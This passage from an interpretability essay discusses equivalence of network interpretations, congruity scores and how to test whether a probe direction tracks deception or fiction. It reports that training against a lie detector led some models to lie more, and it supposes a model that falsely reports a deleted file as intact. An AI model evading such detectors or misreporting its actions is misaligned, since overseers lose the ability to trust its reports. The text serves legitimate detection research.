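Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the steps of an explanation should match the model's activations layer by layer. This excludes algorithms that match only the model's outputs. They also argue that each model has a unique idealised explanation, which the steps should match. Even if they are right, we need a mapping before we can compare a step such as "both inputs are 1" with an activation, so the requirement can't determine the mapping. For example, both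 algorithms for the XOR network match its activations on every ordinary input.

### Equivalence instead of uniqueness

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to the failure of uniqueness by treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To state this precisely, let Π be a map class and let Π⁻¹(A) be the set of all implementations of the interpretation A under those maps. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if

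d(Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂)) < ε

Here d is the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every network in either set has a close neighbour in the other.

Under this definition, AND and OR are equivalent if we may swap 0 and 1 on all wires together, because every device that implements AND then also implements OR. XOR and OR are not equivalent, even though Shagrir's second device implements both, because such a swap never turns an ordinary XOR gate into an OR gate.

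The definition also treats the XOR network's two algorithms as different, at least for maps to whole units. If we remove h₁ and h₂, the remaining two units still implement "one but not both". They can't implement "two detectors", because h₄ doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1) and so can't detect whether the inputs differ. Equivalence therefore removes the harmless ambiguity about labels but leaves the choice between the two algorithms open.

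Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm in a large model, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing activations. Their procedure doesn't require anyone to know what the algorithms are:

1. In each of two networks, find parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change those parts to make variants of each network, which should share its interpretation.
3. Check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other.
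4. Repeat this in both directions with many variants.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |2q − 1|, where q is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is the closer one. It is 1 when the network's own variant is closer half the time, which means that the two families are indistinguishable by their activations, and 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms begin by sorting the list, and two look for duplicates in other ways. They tested 100 variants of each algorithm, 600 networks in total, which differed in size and were all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged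 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with one of the other two averaged only 0.01.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit and that Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If this is reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

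The test with known algorithms is more convincing than the test with model families. Models in one family share training data and much of their design, so their activations might be similar for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. A better test would include two families that share a circuit, or one family whose members use different circuits.

The definition also depends on the map class. Sun and Toneva note that if every map is allowed, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem the sets of implementations are as large as they can be, so equivalence means very little. They also say that equivalence alone doesn't reveal an interpretation, since we may learn that two networks use the same algorithm without learning which one.

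### What the mapping is for

Some purposes don't require us to choose between rival labels. An engineer who adds a vector to a model's activations to shorten its replies needs the vector to work on the inputs users send, but doesn't need to decide whether to call it "brevity" or "impatience".

Detection can tolerate wrong feature labels too. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector built from 1,598 sparse autoencoder features. The researchers picked features whose written descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", then trained a classifier on them. It caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest responses. If one of these features was mislabelled, the classifier could learn to give it little weight.

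That tolerance has limits, because engineers may use a detector on a model that training has since changed. When the researchers used their detector to classify responses for further training, a less sensitive setting led to models that lied much more often. So even an engineer who doesn't care about labels has to know where the detector stops working.

A claim about what a model believes or intends is different, because it is a claim that the label is correct. If we say a model meant to mislead its user when it was only telling a story, we have made a serious mistake, however well the direction predicts the text.

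### Deception or fiction?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is active when the model lies and inactive when it tells the truth. They got all the lies in their test set by asking the model to play a dishonest character, which is an easy way to get lies. The truthful texts are plain answers to factual questions. The researchers label the direction "deception", but the label "fiction" fits the test set just as well.

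The problem is realistic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, including one trained on simple role-play scenarios. The tests used personas that contradict the facts, and the paper reports role-play failures and spurious correlations. It also points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were effectively trained to detect lies. Lying and deception differ because someone can deceive with a carefully chosen true statement.

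Two further kinds of input would separate our labels:

| Input | If the direction tracks deception | If it tracks fiction |
|---|---|---|
| A true answer to a factual question | Inactive | Inactive |
| A lie in a role-play | Active | Active |
| A fairy tale that the user asked for | Inactive | Active |
| A report that a file is intact, after the model deleted it | Active | Inactive |

Only the first two rows are in the test set. If the direction is active in both of the last two rows, neither label is right, and a broader one such as "this text isn't true" would fit better. If it is inactive in both, we need a narrower label, such as "a character is lying".

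Interchange interventions can test whether the model uses the direction. We could copy the activation's value along the direction from a run on the fairy tale into a run on a factual question. If the direction represents fiction, the answer should become more like a story. If it represents deception, the answer should not change, because neither text is deceptive. If we copy the value from the false report instead, only the deception label predicts a change, toward a misleading answer. We would also have to check that the swaps leave the activations in their normal range.

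Someone could defend the label "deception" by calling the fairy tale a false alarm. We can't dismiss this defense outright, because a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. But if we treat every awkward case as an error, no result could count against the label. The researchers should decide before the test how many errors they will accept.

The false report is the hardest case to obtain because, even if a log shows that the model deleted the file, the model may have lost track of this and made an honest mistake. If we can't find clear cases of deception outside role-play, we can still use fairy tales to rule out "fiction", but we can't rule out "a character is lying". Any claim we make then has to leave both remaining labels open.

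It is also possible that no input or intervention would separate the remaining labels, because the model deceives people by playing a character who lies. The same internal state would then occur in the false report and in a story about a liar that the user had asked for. The two cases would differ only outside the network, in what the user had been led to expect. Shagrir might accept that as a reason to assign the state different contents in the two cases. But even closer study of the direction and the activations couldn't show that the model intended to mislead anyone.

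The direction could still be useful in a filter that sends suspicious texts to a human reader. Such a filter can flag some fairy tales as long as it doesn't miss the report about the file, so the fourth row matters even to someone who doesn't care what the model intends.

### What a report of a feature or circuit should state

Readers can judge a proposed mapping only if they know what it was chosen from and how it was tested. For the direction in our example, with invented numbers, a report might include the following:

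| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Map class | Single directions in layer 12, found with a linear probe |
| Criteria | Separates lies from true answers in at least 90 of 100 new texts (result: 95); swaps change the answer as predicted (not yet tested) |
| Rivals tried | "Fiction" also gets 95 of 100; "a character is lying" not tried |
| Range of inputs | English role-plays and factual questions; no fairy tales, and no false reports outside role-play |

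Researchers should report a control along with the map class, such as the score that the same class reaches on an untrained network, because flexible maps can score perfectly even there. For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the map class also includes the dictionary size and the type of autoencoder. Researchers should also report whether the feature recurs when the autoencoder is trained with other random seeds.

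A report of a circuit needs the same four entries, but the rivals include other circuits as well as other names for the same circuit. The report should state whether the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour when the circuit is removed, as it could in the XOR network. The range should cover interventions as well as inputs, because two circuits can produce the same output for every ordinary input but respond differently when a unit fails.

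With the entries in the table, the researchers could say that their direction separates role-play lies from plain true answers, but not yet that it is the model's deception feature.
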